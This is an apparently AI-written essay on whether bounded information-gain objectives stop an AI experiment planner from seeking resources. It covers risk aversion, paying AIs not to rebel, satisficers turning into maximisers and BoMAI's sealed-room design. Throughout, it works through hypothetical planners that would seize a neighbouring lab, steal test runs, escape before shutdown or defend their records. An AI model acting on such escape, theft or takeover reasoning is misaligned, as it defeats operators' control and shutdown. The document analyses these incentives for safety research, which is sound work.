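New hypotheses and erased records both add entropy. If the score subtracts whatever entropy the planner adds, the planner gains nothing by adding it, and the total depends only on the initial and final entropy. This correction is easy to accept for erased records, because forgetting an answer does not improve the laboratory's knowledge. It is harsh for new hypotheses because it can penalize a useful idea. The inspector's third explanation accounted for the results but raised her entropy slightly, so a planner in her place would lose 0.004 bits for thinking of it.

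### Who decides what joins the list?

The incentives depend on who can change the list as well as on how the designers keep score.

If the designer fixes every expansion in advance, the planner gains nothing by inventing hypotheses. Under fresh scoring, ten scheduled batches give the planner a ceiling of 17.7 bits and a strong reason to keep running until the tenth. Under original-space scoring, it has a reason to prevent later batches if they use up its tests, but it can do so only if it can change the schedule. Full-space scoring fits this case best, since the designer can count all the batches at the start.

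In most real laboratories, human scientists decide whether to add hypotheses as the work goes on. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to introduce a theory outside their model, though they suggest that a measure of how badly the current hypotheses predict the data might prompt it. A planner that selects and reports the data could influence such a measure. It gains by making the current hypotheses look worse than they are under fresh scoring, and better than they are under original-space scoring.

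Full-space scoring is less safe here than it first appears. The scientists can't list their future ideas, so they would have to rewrite the starting list each time they had one, much as Wenmackers and Romeijn give a new theory a prior retroactively. In the example with eight enzymes, the planner's score drops from 3 to 2.7 bits when the batch arrives, and another 1.47 bits become available. A greedy planner would avoid the batch because of the immediate drop, but one that plans the whole campaign would favor it because the highest score it can reach rises by 1.17 bits.

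The planner might control the list of hypotheses itself, as it would have to if it worked without supervision. Fresh scoring then has no bound, and original-space scoring gives the planner no reason to add a hypothesis. Full-space scoring is possible in principle, because the way a program generates hypotheses limits which ones it can propose. Djajadikerta describes an early example, the Automated Mathematician, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in the way it represented mathematics. A designer could assign a finite-entropy prior over everything such a generator might produce, and the bound would then hold regardless of when the planner produced each hypothesis.

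A narrow generator makes that prior easier to write, but the planner may then never generate the equivalent of cholera in the water. Djajadikerta worries that systems meant to do science from start to finish will have much the same limitation, because they can judge a new idea by little except its consistency with existing science. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would also generate its own theories to explain data, so its designers would have to decide which theories it could generate and how much probability each should start with.

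## Does the bound discourage risky bids for resources?

Most ways of getting a lot of resources quickly can fail. A planner that tries to take over a neighbouring laboratory may succeed, or its operators may notice and switch it off. A bound doesn't affect a choice between guaranteed amounts, but it can change how a planner weighs risky choices like this one.

An agent is *risk-averse* in a resource if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. This happens when each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. For example, someone who values the second $100 less than the first would rather have $100 than an even chance of $200 or nothing. A *risk-neutral* agent cares only about the average, so it is indifferent between the two.

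### One sure test or a chance of unlimited tests

Suppose the drug laboratory has not started work, so the planner has one bit of uncertainty, and the operators have promised it one run of the 90% test. The planner could instead try to seize a laboratory where it could run unlimited tests. The attempt has a 50% chance of working, and if it fails, the operators switch the planner off before it has run any tests.

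The promised run leaves an expected 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The bid for more resources leaves either zero bits or one bit with equal probability, an average of 0.5, so the planner keeps its one run. By contrast, a paperclip maker with steel for one clip would give that up for an even chance of steel for a million.

Eight promised runs leave 0.008 bits still to learn, so the planner turns down an attempt with a 99% chance of success, which would leave 0.01 bits on average. A bigger prize would not change this, because no number of tests is worth more than one bit. In general, if a planner's sure tests would give it a fraction f of its ceiling, it refuses every all-or-nothing attempt whose chance of success is below f. That threshold is 53% with one sure test, 74% with two, 86% with three, 96% with five and 99.2% with eight.

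The bound alone does not produce this caution. With eight equally likely enzymes and three perfect tests, each test yields one bit until the right enzyme is identified. A planner guaranteed one test would give it up for an even chance of getting all three or none, because the gamble's expected gain is 1.5 bits. The planner is risk-neutral up to the three-bit limit, so it would refuse this gamble only if it were guaranteed at least two tests.

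A planner can also have so much to learn that the bound hardly discourages risky bids. If a laboratory has to find the targets of 1,000 drugs, each of which blocks A or B, then 100 sure runs on different drugs yield 53 of the 1,000 possible bits. The planner would give up those runs for any gamble with more than a 5.3% chance of unlimited testing. A planner working on the gene map, with its 16 million bits, would be at least as willing to gamble.

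For some questions, a planner would even make reckless bets. Suppose the only way to tell A from B is an instrument that costs $1 million. A planner with $900,000 can learn nothing with that money, so it would bet all of it on a 10% chance of winning the missing $100,000.

### Three kinds of caution

The information gain of the planner that measures the drug's binding strength grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. It gets about five bits from 999 tests and about ten from a million, so it values an even chance of a million tests about the same as a certain 999. The planner is therefore severely risk-averse even without a bound. But because its score has no ceiling, a large enough prize always makes the gamble worth taking. The planner would refuse to trade its 999 tests for an even chance of 900,000, but would accept an even chance of two million.

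Economists call a score of this shape *logarithmic utility*, and agents who have it become more willing to take risks as they get richer. After 999 tests, the planner would value about 30,600 more guaranteed tests the same as a 50% chance of a million more.

Another standard shape is *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. The score never exceeds 1, and each extra dollar closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to 1. A CARA agent makes the same choices between gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million.

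The table shows the sure amount that each agent considers as good as an even chance of a larger prize.

| Agent | Prize of 100 | Prize of 10,000 | Prize of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker (clips) | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Binding strength (tests) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| CARA with α = 0.01 (dollars) | 38 | 69 | 69 |
| Two enzymes, 90% test (tests) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

Before the first run, the two-enzyme planner looks much like a CARA agent, since each run is expected to close about 40% to just over 50% of the remaining gap to its ceiling. The planner that measures binding strength also has a ceiling if the strength is rounded to the nearest tenth of σ, but it needs about 10,000 guaranteed tests before it refuses attempts with less than a 95% chance of success, while the two-enzyme planner needs five.

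### Machines that are cheap to satisfy

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this kind of reasoning to conflicts between AI systems and people. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in a system that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so, because it has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from an attack that may fail. If nobody can build reliably safe systems, Shulman suggested, people might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands they could easily satisfy and by credibly committing to reward cooperation.

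In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on their joint work, his collaborator Anna Salamon considers agents that want up to n copies of a particular genome. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe has enough room for all the copies, so the agent prefers getting that for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything. If n copies would fill the universe, the agent prefers the 10% chance. In experiment planning, the two-enzyme question is like the case with a small n, and the gene map is like the case with a large one.

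Salamon then considers an n far larger than the universe could hold. Such an agent would stake everything on a tiny chance that strange physics gives access to vastly more resources. She suggests that even this agent may be fairly risk-averse, because its ability to do physics experiments would not grow in proportion to the share of the universe it controlled.

Shulman's proposal requires only an objective that a few sure tests bring close to its ceiling, as they do for the two-enzyme planner. The objective does not have to be strictly satiable.

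### The $394 offer

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that AI companies train their systems to approximate CARA in resources and pay them for their work. A system could have any final goal, and the report gives acquiring knowledge as an example. If training produced a system with the wrong goal, its caution about resources would still make it willing to accept a modest wage.

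In the main example, α is 0.01 per dollar. The system believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning enormous resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it believes there is only a 51% chance they will pay. Since utility cannot exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 at about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, that offer is equivalent to about 10 cents a day indefinitely.

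The price depends heavily on how confident the system is that it will be paid. By the same formula, a system that was 90% sure of payment would need $81, one that was 50.1% sure would need $622, and no sum would persuade one that was 50% sure.

For the drug planner, the equivalent of $394 is seven runs of the test. If there is a 51% chance that the operators keep their promise, a promise of seven runs is worth an expected 0.503 bits and a promise of six is worth 0.497. An even chance of unlimited tests is worth 0.5 bits, so seven is the fewest runs that would make the planner prefer the promise. If each run costs $10,000, the operators have to promise $70,000 worth of work.

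Forethought argues that companies would not have to choose α precisely. With an α ten thousand times smaller, the system is almost risk-neutral about sums near $1,000, but it would still prefer $3.94 million to an even chance of controlling the universe. That is about $1,000 a day, which Forethought expects to be much less than the value of a day's work by a superintelligent system.

Too much caution causes a different problem, because it can make small thefts more attractive. Suppose the system can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01 it cooperates. At 0.1 it steals, because the nearly certain $10 is worth 0.63 to it and the promised $394 is worth only 0.51. The drug planner has the same weakness. One stolen run with a 99% chance of success is worth 0.526 bits, while a promise of eight runs that the planner half trusts is worth 0.506.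 The same steep curve that makes a large takeover unattractive makes small thefts more attractive, unless the planner trusts its operators.

No payment will deter a system that is surer its bid for resources would succeed than that it would be paid. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker systems to come first, including earlier versions of the same system partway through training. These weaker systems could suspect that an apparent opportunity to seize resources was a test, or that monitors were watching. People could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe.

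A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether caution would remove the warning that failed rebellions give, since cautious systems would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that a system paid to show that it has the wrong goals would give a similar warning without the damage. The reader's worry applies to the drug planner. With eight guaranteed tests, it would make a bid for resources only if it expected a chance of success above 99.2%.

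### Would a trained system stay cautious?

A program that calculates expected information gain gets its attitude to risk from the formula, but a neural network has to learn one, and people can safely train it only on small gambles. Forethought relies on experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then offered it gambles with astronomical stakes.

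Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option in about 2% of the astronomical cases. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran to 39%. Some of the caution carried over a gap of 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues say it is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Even a rebellion rate of a few percent matters, because a system will probably have more than one opportunity to rebel.

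Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models on a written description of a cautious character. The Gemma models became about as cautious as models given the description in their prompts, while the Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference, and such excess caution is the fault that leads to petty theft.

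Models without such training are much less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles at about 5% less than their average payoff at the lowest stakes and 15% less at $10 million. At a 15% discount, an even chance of $20 million is worth about $8.5 million, whereas an agent with α at 0.01 would pay about $69 for it.

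### What a failed bid can take away

Forethought's system ends up with nothing if its rebellion fails. An experiment planner normally keeps credit for what it has learned, so if its bid for resources fails, it loses only the information it could still have gained. After eight runs that all point to enzyme A, that loss is at most 0.62 millionths of a bit.

The planner is also more willing to take risks at this point than it was at the start. Before the first run, it preferred one sure test to a 50% chance of unlimited tests. Now it would give up one sure test for a 10% chance of unlimited tests, because the chance is worth 0.062 millionths of a bit and the sure test is worth 0.059. It would take eight contrary results in a row to bring the odds back to even, so a single test is very unlikely to change much. The planner is almost risk-neutral over the next eight tests because each is worth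 about as much as the one before.

If the operators plan to switch the planner off tomorrow, it has no guaranteed tests to lose by taking a risk. A 1% chance of escaping to another laboratory is worth 6 billionths of a bit, while staying put is worth nothing. The operators could make the planner cautious again by promising it more tests, but then they would have to let it keep running.

However, if the score counts only what the planner knows at the end of the campaign and a failed bid destroys the planner's records, the planner refuses any bid with more than about a 0.6-in-a-million chance of failure. Failure would lose it almost a full bit, while success would still gain it at most 0.62 millionths of a bit.

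Thornley uses "banking" to mean securing some progress before a disaster can prevent it, and he thinks almost every goal allows it. A paperclip maker can bank by making paperclips now. He thinks this favours cooperation, since a system that banks its pay still benefits from having cooperated even if disaster follows. A planner that gets permanent credit for each experiment banks automatically. Because the credit is permanent, its operators also cannot threaten to take it away.

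### Catastrophes and threats

CARA utility is bounded above but not below. An appendix to the Forethought report describes a hypothetical system that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score falls exponentially as red clips accumulate. At α = 0.01, an outcome with 2,000 more red clips than blue scores about −485 million. The system would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue clips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

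Such a system might seize power just to prevent catastrophes. The appendix gives an example in which it would cooperate instead. There is an independent 20% chance of 2,000 red clips, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling cuts the chance to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but in about half of those cases the system has been paid and has made 394 blue clips, which make the catastrophe far less bad by its own measure. The chance of a catastrophe without those blue clips is 9.8%, slightly below the 10% under rebellion, so the system cooperates.

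This reply is unnecessary for the drug planner, because its score has a lower bound. At worst, the planner learns nothing and keeps its one bit of uncertainty, so it would not sacrifice much to avoid a one-in-100-million risk.

A planner with bounded information gain can still respond to threats. Suppose its score depends on what it knows at the end, and an outsider tells it to help with a takeover or lose its records. Extra resources are then valuable for defending the records, which are worth nearly a bit.

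The planner's operators can answer with a threat of their own, and they are better placed to carry it out. They can watch the planner closely, they control its equipment, and the planner may suspect that the outsider's message is a test. Suppose the outsider would destroy the records with 2% probability if the planner refused and 1% if it obeyed, while the operators would erase them with 10% probability if it obeyed the outsider. Obeying then carries a risk of about 11% and refusing a risk of 2%, so the planner refuses. If the operators could not detect that it had obeyed the outsider, it would obey.

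The operators themselves endanger the records, since they may make mistakes, lose their funding or change their minds. With a 1% risk of loss each year, the planner has an 18% chance of losing its records within 20 years. A single escape attempt with a 5% chance of failure would be safer if success removed the yearly risk.

A defender of CARA can reply that a cautious agent is short-sighted in practice. With α at 0.01, it cares mostly about its next $400 or so, which it would earn in 40 days at $10 a day. An escape attempt would risk that money to guard against a distant danger. This reply also works for a planner that gets permanent credit for each experiment, but not for one whose score depends on what it still knows after 20 years.

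### Bids that cost nothing to try

This caution depends on the planner having something to lose. Asking for more reagents, applying for computing time or placing an order rarely puts existing tests at risk. Suppose the operators have promised eight runs, and the planner can also submit a form requesting unlimited runs. If the request has a 1% chance of approval and a refusal has no consequences, sending it adds 0.00008 bits to the planner's expected total. The planner sends the form for the same reason that it accepts a free ninth test under the certainty argument, and it sends another the next day unless its objective penalizes asking.

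## What must be added before the bound limits what an agent takes?

The planner that submits a request form every day does so because its objective has no penalty for asking. The certainty argument also relied on this kind of omission, since its fourth premise was that nothing in the objective counts against getting or using resources. The simplest repair is to add a penalty for the resources the planner uses.

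### A price on resources

Suppose the designers score a campaign as the information it gains minus λ for every unit of resources it uses, where λ is a price in bits per unit. Let H be the prior entropy, I the total information gain and R the resources used, and let E[·] stand for the planner's expected value. A plan that does nothing gains nothing and uses nothing, so it scores zero. The rest takes three lines:

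1. The best plan scores at least as well as doing nothing, so E[I] − λE[R] ≥ 0.
2. Therefore E[R] ≤ E[I]/λ.
3. The expected total gain cannot exceed the prior entropy, so E[R] ≤ H/λ.

Suppose a laboratory has to find out whether each of 20 drugs blocks enzyme A or enzyme B, and the two are equally likely for each drug. The prior entropy is 20 bits. If the objective subtracts 0.01 bits for each kilowatt-hour used, the best plan uses at most 20/0.01 = 2,000 kilowatt-hours on average.

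The proof assumes nothing about the experiments, so the cap also covers instruments nobody has invented yet. Actual use is usually far below the cap. If each run of the 90% test takes one kilowatt-hour, the best plan is to test each drug until one enzyme is four results ahead. That takes about five runs per drug, or 100 kilowatt-hours in total.

The energy penalty also changes how the campaign ends. After eight results in favour of A, a ninth test was expected to yield 0.06 millionths of a bit, and a planner without the penalty would run it. At 0.01 bits per kilowatt-hour, the test is worth running only if it uses less than about 20 joules, enough to light a ten-watt bulb for two seconds.

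A penalty on resource use does not limit an agent with an unbounded objective in the same way. Suppose a paperclip maker scores one point per clip, needs one kilowatt-hour to make each clip, and loses 0.01 points per kilowatt-hour. It gains a net 0.99 points from every kilowatt-hour, so it uses all it can get. If the penalty is above one point, it makes no clips at all. No penalty makes it stop at a moderate number, and the designers must know how efficiently it can make clips to choose a penalty that stops it. When the objective is information gain and the prior entropy is finite, any positive penalty puts a finite cap on resource use.

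A penalty on energy use can stop some agents whose objectives are unbounded. The planner that measures binding strength stops eventually, because its gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. But whether and when it stops depends on its instruments. If it found an instrument whose error halved with each further kilowatt-hour, it would gain one bit per kilowatt-hour for as long as it ran, and a penalty of 0.01 bits per kilowatt-hour would never stop it.

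The designers also have to penalize the planner for the resources it uses, without rewarding it for the resources it produces. If they penalized net use instead, the planner could build solar panels and gain 0.01 bits for every surplus kilowatt-hour. Its score would have no upper limit, even though its net use stayed below the cap.

### How many tests are worth their price?

Statisticians worked out the stopping point long before anyone applied the question to AI. They usually measure information in *nats*, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

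The American statistician Herman Chernoff published a rule in 1959 for choosing experiments one at a time when each observation has a small cost c. He describes the reasoning in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973). For two simple hypotheses, the experimenter should stop when the expected loss from a wrong decision is about as small as c. Reaching that point takes about

ln(1/c) / K

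observations, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions for one observation. K is the average evidence per test. For the 90% test it is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. At a cost of 0.001 nats per test, the formula gives 6.9/1.76, or about four tests.

Chernoff's experimenter incurs a loss for choosing wrongly, whereas the planner's loss is the remaining entropy. The leading term is the same for both when c is small, but the exact answer for the planner is a little higher. At 0.001 nats, the planner's best rule is to stop when one enzyme is five results ahead, which takes just over six tests on average. Chernoff warns that his approximation is very coarse for moderate sample sizes.

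The binding-strength planner runs far more tests before it stops. Its total gain is ½ ln(1 + n) nats after n tests, so the next test adds roughly 1/(2n) nats. It stops when that gain falls to c, after about 1/(2c) tests, or 500 if c is again 0.001 nats.

| Price per test (nats) | Two enzymes, Chernoff's formula | Two enzymes, best rule (average) | Two enzymes, H/λ cap | Binding strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
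| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 69 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 693 | 499 |
| 0.0001 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6,931 | 4,999 |

Cutting the penalty for each test by a factor of ten adds one or two tests to the two-enzyme campaign, but it makes the binding-strength campaign ten times as long. If designers set the penalty a thousand times too low, they would hardly notice in the two-enzyme campaign, but the binding-strength campaign would run a thousand times as many tests.

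The two-enzyme planner's campaigns are short because each test gives strong evidence. Chernoff points out that his result breaks down when the rival hypotheses lie next to each other, as when an experimenter asks whether one drug has a higher response rate than another. If the two rates are almost equal, K is close to zero and the number of tests given by the formula is enormous, although the answer supplies only one bit. The H/λ cap still holds. With λ at 0.001 nats per test, a planner scored on that one bit would run at most 693 tests on average, and none if the tests were weak enough.

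The choice of experiment also affects how many resources the agent uses. Chernoff recommends the experiment that would give the strongest evidence for the currently favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis were true. He reports that the greedy rule, which he credits to Lindley, is not optimal for small c except in special symmetric problems.

The two by-product tests from the misspecified example show the difference, if the drug does block A this time. When A is already probable, the greedy planner picks test 1, which gives an average of 0.60 nats in favour of A, while Chernoff's rule picks test 2, which gives 1.27. At 0.001 nats per test, the greedy planner needs about 12 tests and Chernoff's rule about five.

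If experiments have different costs, Chernoff says to compare information per unit cost. Kawamura sets out to maximise the same quantity in *Asymptotic Behavior of Sequential Design with Costs of Experiments*. A 99% test that costs three times as much as the 90% test gives 4.5 nats, or 1.5 per unit cost, compared with 1.76 for the 90% test. A planner that pays for its resources would therefore repeat the 90% test, while one that pays nothing and has a limited number of runs would always choose the 99% test.

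### What the cap leaves out

The cap applies only to resources whose use the designers penalize. If the score includes a penalty for electricity but not for reagents, the planner has the same reason as before to take all the reagents in its neighbour's warehouse. The penalty can make taking unpenalized resources more attractive. If a calculation would take 50 kilowatt-hours on the planner's own computers, the planner avoids a half-bit penalty by running it on somebody else's. If the score depends on a meter reading, the planner also gains by using power that the meter does not record.

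Penalizing the use of resources also differs from penalizing their possession. With a penalty on each test, a planner allowed unlimited runs would carry out only a few. But it could take control of a second laboratory and leave it idle without penalty, and that laboratory would be useful insurance against a breakdown in the first.

An agent can get some resources using very little electricity. The daily request form had a 1% chance of winning unlimited runs and added 0.00008 bits to the planner's expected total. At 0.01 bits per kilowatt-hour, the form is worth sending if it takes less than 0.008 kilowatt-hours, which is much more than an email takes. A more capable planner might persuade a company to lend it a thousand machines by sending a few messages. Its 2,000 kilowatt-hours would limit its own electricity but not its influence over other people's equipment. Bostrom's spacecraft that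 copies itself is the extreme case, if the designers count the resources used for the launch but not those the copies consume.

A cap on average use still allows a small chance of very heavy use. Suppose the laboratory is 99% sure that a sample contains no foreign DNA. If it does contain some, the planner has to read a sequence of 1,000 letters, each equally likely to be any of four, which takes 2,000 bits. The prior entropy is 0.08 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 20 bits, so the cap on average use is again about 2,000 kilowatt-hours. But in the 1% of cases where the planner finds DNA, it has 2,000 bits left to gain and could use up to 200,000 kilowatt-hours to gain them.

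This risk does not arise with the 20 drugs. There are about a million possible answers, all equally likely at the start, so no test result can leave the planner with more than 20 bits of entropy. Its expected further energy use therefore stays below 2,000 kilowatt-hours throughout the campaign. Designers who want to rule out rare large plans should check the highest entropy the planner could reach, because the prior entropy does not limit it.

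The proof caps only what the planner expects to use, so actual use can exceed the cap if the planner is wrong about how much it uses. A planner that underestimates its electricity use tenfold could use 20,000 kilowatt-hours while expecting to use 2,000. An agent can also use more than it expects if its hypotheses are wrong. The agent that thought a fair coin landed heads either 25% or 75% of the time would, at 0.001 nats per toss, stop once one side was eight tosses ahead. It would expect this to take 16 tosses, but with a fair coin it would take 64 on average.

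Finally, the proof needs a do-nothing plan that scores zero. Suppose the score depends on what the planner knows at the end, the planner has already learned all 20 bits, and someone threatens to erase its records. Doing nothing would now lose 20 bits, so the planner would use up to 2,000 kilowatt-hours on defence. The energy it has already used does not affect this choice, so another unforeseen threat could justify using another 2,000. Permanent credit for each experiment, which also made the planner bolder near its ceiling, would remove this problem.

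### Stopping at 95% certainty

Instead of setting a price, designers could tell the planner that 95% certainty is enough. There are two quite different ways to program this.

One way is a hard rule that the program runs tests until one enzyme's probability reaches 95%, then halts. With the 90% test, this happens when one enzyme is two results ahead, at 98.8%. The program also needs a time limit, because if every repeat comes from the same contaminated batch of cells, the leading enzyme's probability stays at 90% and the program never halts.

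The other way is to score the planner on whether it reaches 95%, which makes it maximise the probability of doing so before its deadline. That probability is 82% with two tests, 96.8% with four and 99.9% with eight. It never reaches 100%, so extra reagents are always worth having and the certainty argument applies again. A reply under Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes the general point that an agent maximising the probability of passing a threshold is an ordinary maximiser whose utility is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

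The threshold score has another fault if it depends on the probability at the end of the campaign. Once the probability reaches 98.8%, the next test has an 11% chance of a contrary result, which would lower it to 90%. The planner would therefore turn down a free test. If a colleague wanted to run one and add the result to the records, the planner would score higher by preventing it.

A hard stopping rule works differently when it interrupts a planner that is still maximising information gain. A planner that runs one test at a time halts with 0.095 bits of uncertainty left. But if the rule checks the probability only when results come in, the planner can order eight tests as a single batch and finish with an average of 0.008 bits, so the rule leads it to order more tests at once. To avoid this, the designers would have to build the rule into how the planner chooses plans, not only into a switch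 that turns it off.

Armstrong's post is about a *satisficer*, a program that accepts any plan that reaches a target level of expected utility. In his example, the target is an expected nine paperclips. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met its target and has no reason to make more or to count them again.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer may not remain a satisficer. For any utility function, a maximiser can be expected to do at least as well as a satisficer, because it always takes the best option. A satisficer that could modify itself could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser. If the target needs a complicated plan and self-modification is easy, this may be the simplest way to reach it. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers ban every version of this change.

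The argument shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer will do it. Suppose the drug planner's target is an expected 0.9 bits. Four runs of the test give 0.92, so a plan with four runs qualifies. Seizing the building next door and writing a program that maximises information gain also qualify, and the target does not rank these plans. As one commenter on the post noted, a satisficing agent is not well defined when it has more than one way to meet its goal. If the planner's program first examines plans that use few resources, it runs the test four times and stops.

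Another commenter gave a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected total of nine paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

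A satisficer is modest only if its target is well below what it can reach with the resources people have given it. Sally's target is the highest expected score the game allows, so only a maximiser can meet it. A target of 8.5 would leave her as she was. Similarly, the drug planner can easily reach its target of 0.9 bits with the eight runs it has been promised. If the designers raised the target to 0.999 bits, it would need about a dozen runs, so every plan that qualified would involve getting more runs.

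A third commenter observed that a simple way to satisfice is often to build a helper that gathers resources and maximises, and that the helper may carry on after the satisficer has met its goal. A penalty on resource use would help if it also covered what the helper used.

Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) extends the worry beyond self-modification. The argument relies on what he calls retargetability, meaning that the same decision procedure would lead to different outcomes if given a different goal. An agent can reach more outcomes if it has resources and stays switched on, so more of the possible goals favour both. This claim is about goals in general, so it is weaker evidence about the drug planner, whose goal is known.

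### Using information gain to decide when to ask for help

Designers can also use the bound without making information gain the objective. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the paper with the human mentor, does this. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in *episodes*, each with a fixed number of steps. In most episodes it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward from a human operator. In the others the mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns by watching.

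Before each episode, BoMAI calculates IG, the information it expects to gain about the world and about the mentor's way of acting if the mentor takes over. It then hands over control with probability

p = min(1, η × IG),

where η is a constant that the designers choose. If η is 0.1 per bit and BoMAI expects to learn two bits, it asks for help with probability 20%.

The paper's Limited Exploration Theorem bounds the sum of p² over all episodes. Because p is never more than η × IG, the expected gain from a handover is at least p/η. BoMAI hands over with probability p, so its expected gain from the episode is at least p²/η. Its expected total gain over all episodes cannot exceed the prior entropy, so it expects the sum of p² to be at most η times the prior entropy. With a prior entropy of 20 bits and η at 0.1, that limit is 2, so BoMAI expects at most 200 episodes in which its chance of asking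 for help is 10% or higher.

That figure uses BoMAI's own probabilities. To get a guarantee for the actual world, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter divide by the prior probability of the truth. If the truth is one of about a million equally likely possibilities, the limit rises from 2 to about two million. The limit is still finite, but it barely constrains what happens in any particular year of operation.

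The theorem also limits only the sum of the squares of p, so the number of consultations can keep growing. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to only about 1.6, but the expected number of consultations would be 7.5 after 1,000 episodes and 14.4 after a million, and it would grow without limit. BoMAI asks more and more rarely, but the theorem does not imply that it ever stops asking.

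The theorem assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include both the true world and the mentor's true way of acting. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run an agent with hypothesis spaces that large.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an earlier agent, Inq, that explores without a mentor. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to bring the most information, and is more likely to follow one that is expected to bring more. They chose a prior with finite entropy and prove that the probability of exploring falls to zero.

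Limiting the total amount of exploration does not make it safe. Cohen and colleagues later proved that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment must try everything again and again. If no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and they count that loss as incapacitation. Inq is an agent of this kind. The finite entropy limits how much it can learn, but a single experiment could destroy it. Their solution is to have the mentor, a person who knows the dangers, choose the exploratory actions.

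In BoMAI, information gain sets how often the agent asks for help, and the agent never tries to increase it. Its lack of ambition comes instead from running on a computer in a sealed room with the operator and maximizing only the current episode's reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI could affect the outside world only after its rewards were fixed, so gaining power there would not increase them.

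BoMAI also has to believe this, and its experience might not settle the matter. Its reward could be what the operator gives, or it could be whatever number the computer's memory holds, which somebody outside could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore use a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as it changes takes more memory than treating it as frozen until the door opens. If so, and if the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI probably ends up planning with a harmless hypothesis.

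Their evidence for the assumption is thin, as they admit. They looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and found that tasks with more variables tended to need larger neural networks. The widest layers had 8 and 24 units for tasks with three and four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. The result also concerns the long run, and they offer only informal arguments about how BoMAI would behave early on.

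An experiment planner would be hard to fit into this design. A drug laboratory needs reagents from suppliers, and its results matter because people outside act on them. If the planner has to order supplies during an episode, the room is no longer sealed. The design suits questions that someone can settle by reasoning or with equipment already in the room.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also describe a version of BoMAI whose objective is a measure of information. At the end of each episode it receives a description of a hypothetical event and the probability that the operator gives to that event. The score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what then occurs. This is never above zero, so this objective is bounded too. They say that without the sealed room, this version would still have an incentive to gain arbitrary power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

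## What do proposed designs and existing systems show?

Nobody has built BoMAI, a design that uses expected information gain to decide when to ask for help. Some other designs use information gain to choose experiments, while others avoid choosing experiments. A few simple knowledge-seeking agents have run in simulation.

### Scientist AI's experiment generator

In their 2025 paper warning about innocuous goals, Bengio and colleagues also proposed Scientist AI, an alternative to AI agents. It would work out which theories best explain a body of data and would answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. They argue that it could still speed up experimental science. The system would keep a probability for each theory and propose experiments to help tell the theories apart. Humans would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle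 would repeat.

Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network, the *generator*, to propose them. The more information an experiment should give about the theories, the more likely the generator should be to propose it. Calculating each gain exactly would take too much computing, so another network, the *estimator*, learns to predict it from invented results. Each training example takes three steps:

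1. The generator proposes an experiment, such as the 90% test of the drug.
2. Scientist AI draws a theory at random according to its current probabilities, say enzyme A.
3. It draws a result that the experiment might give if that theory were true, say "no effect".

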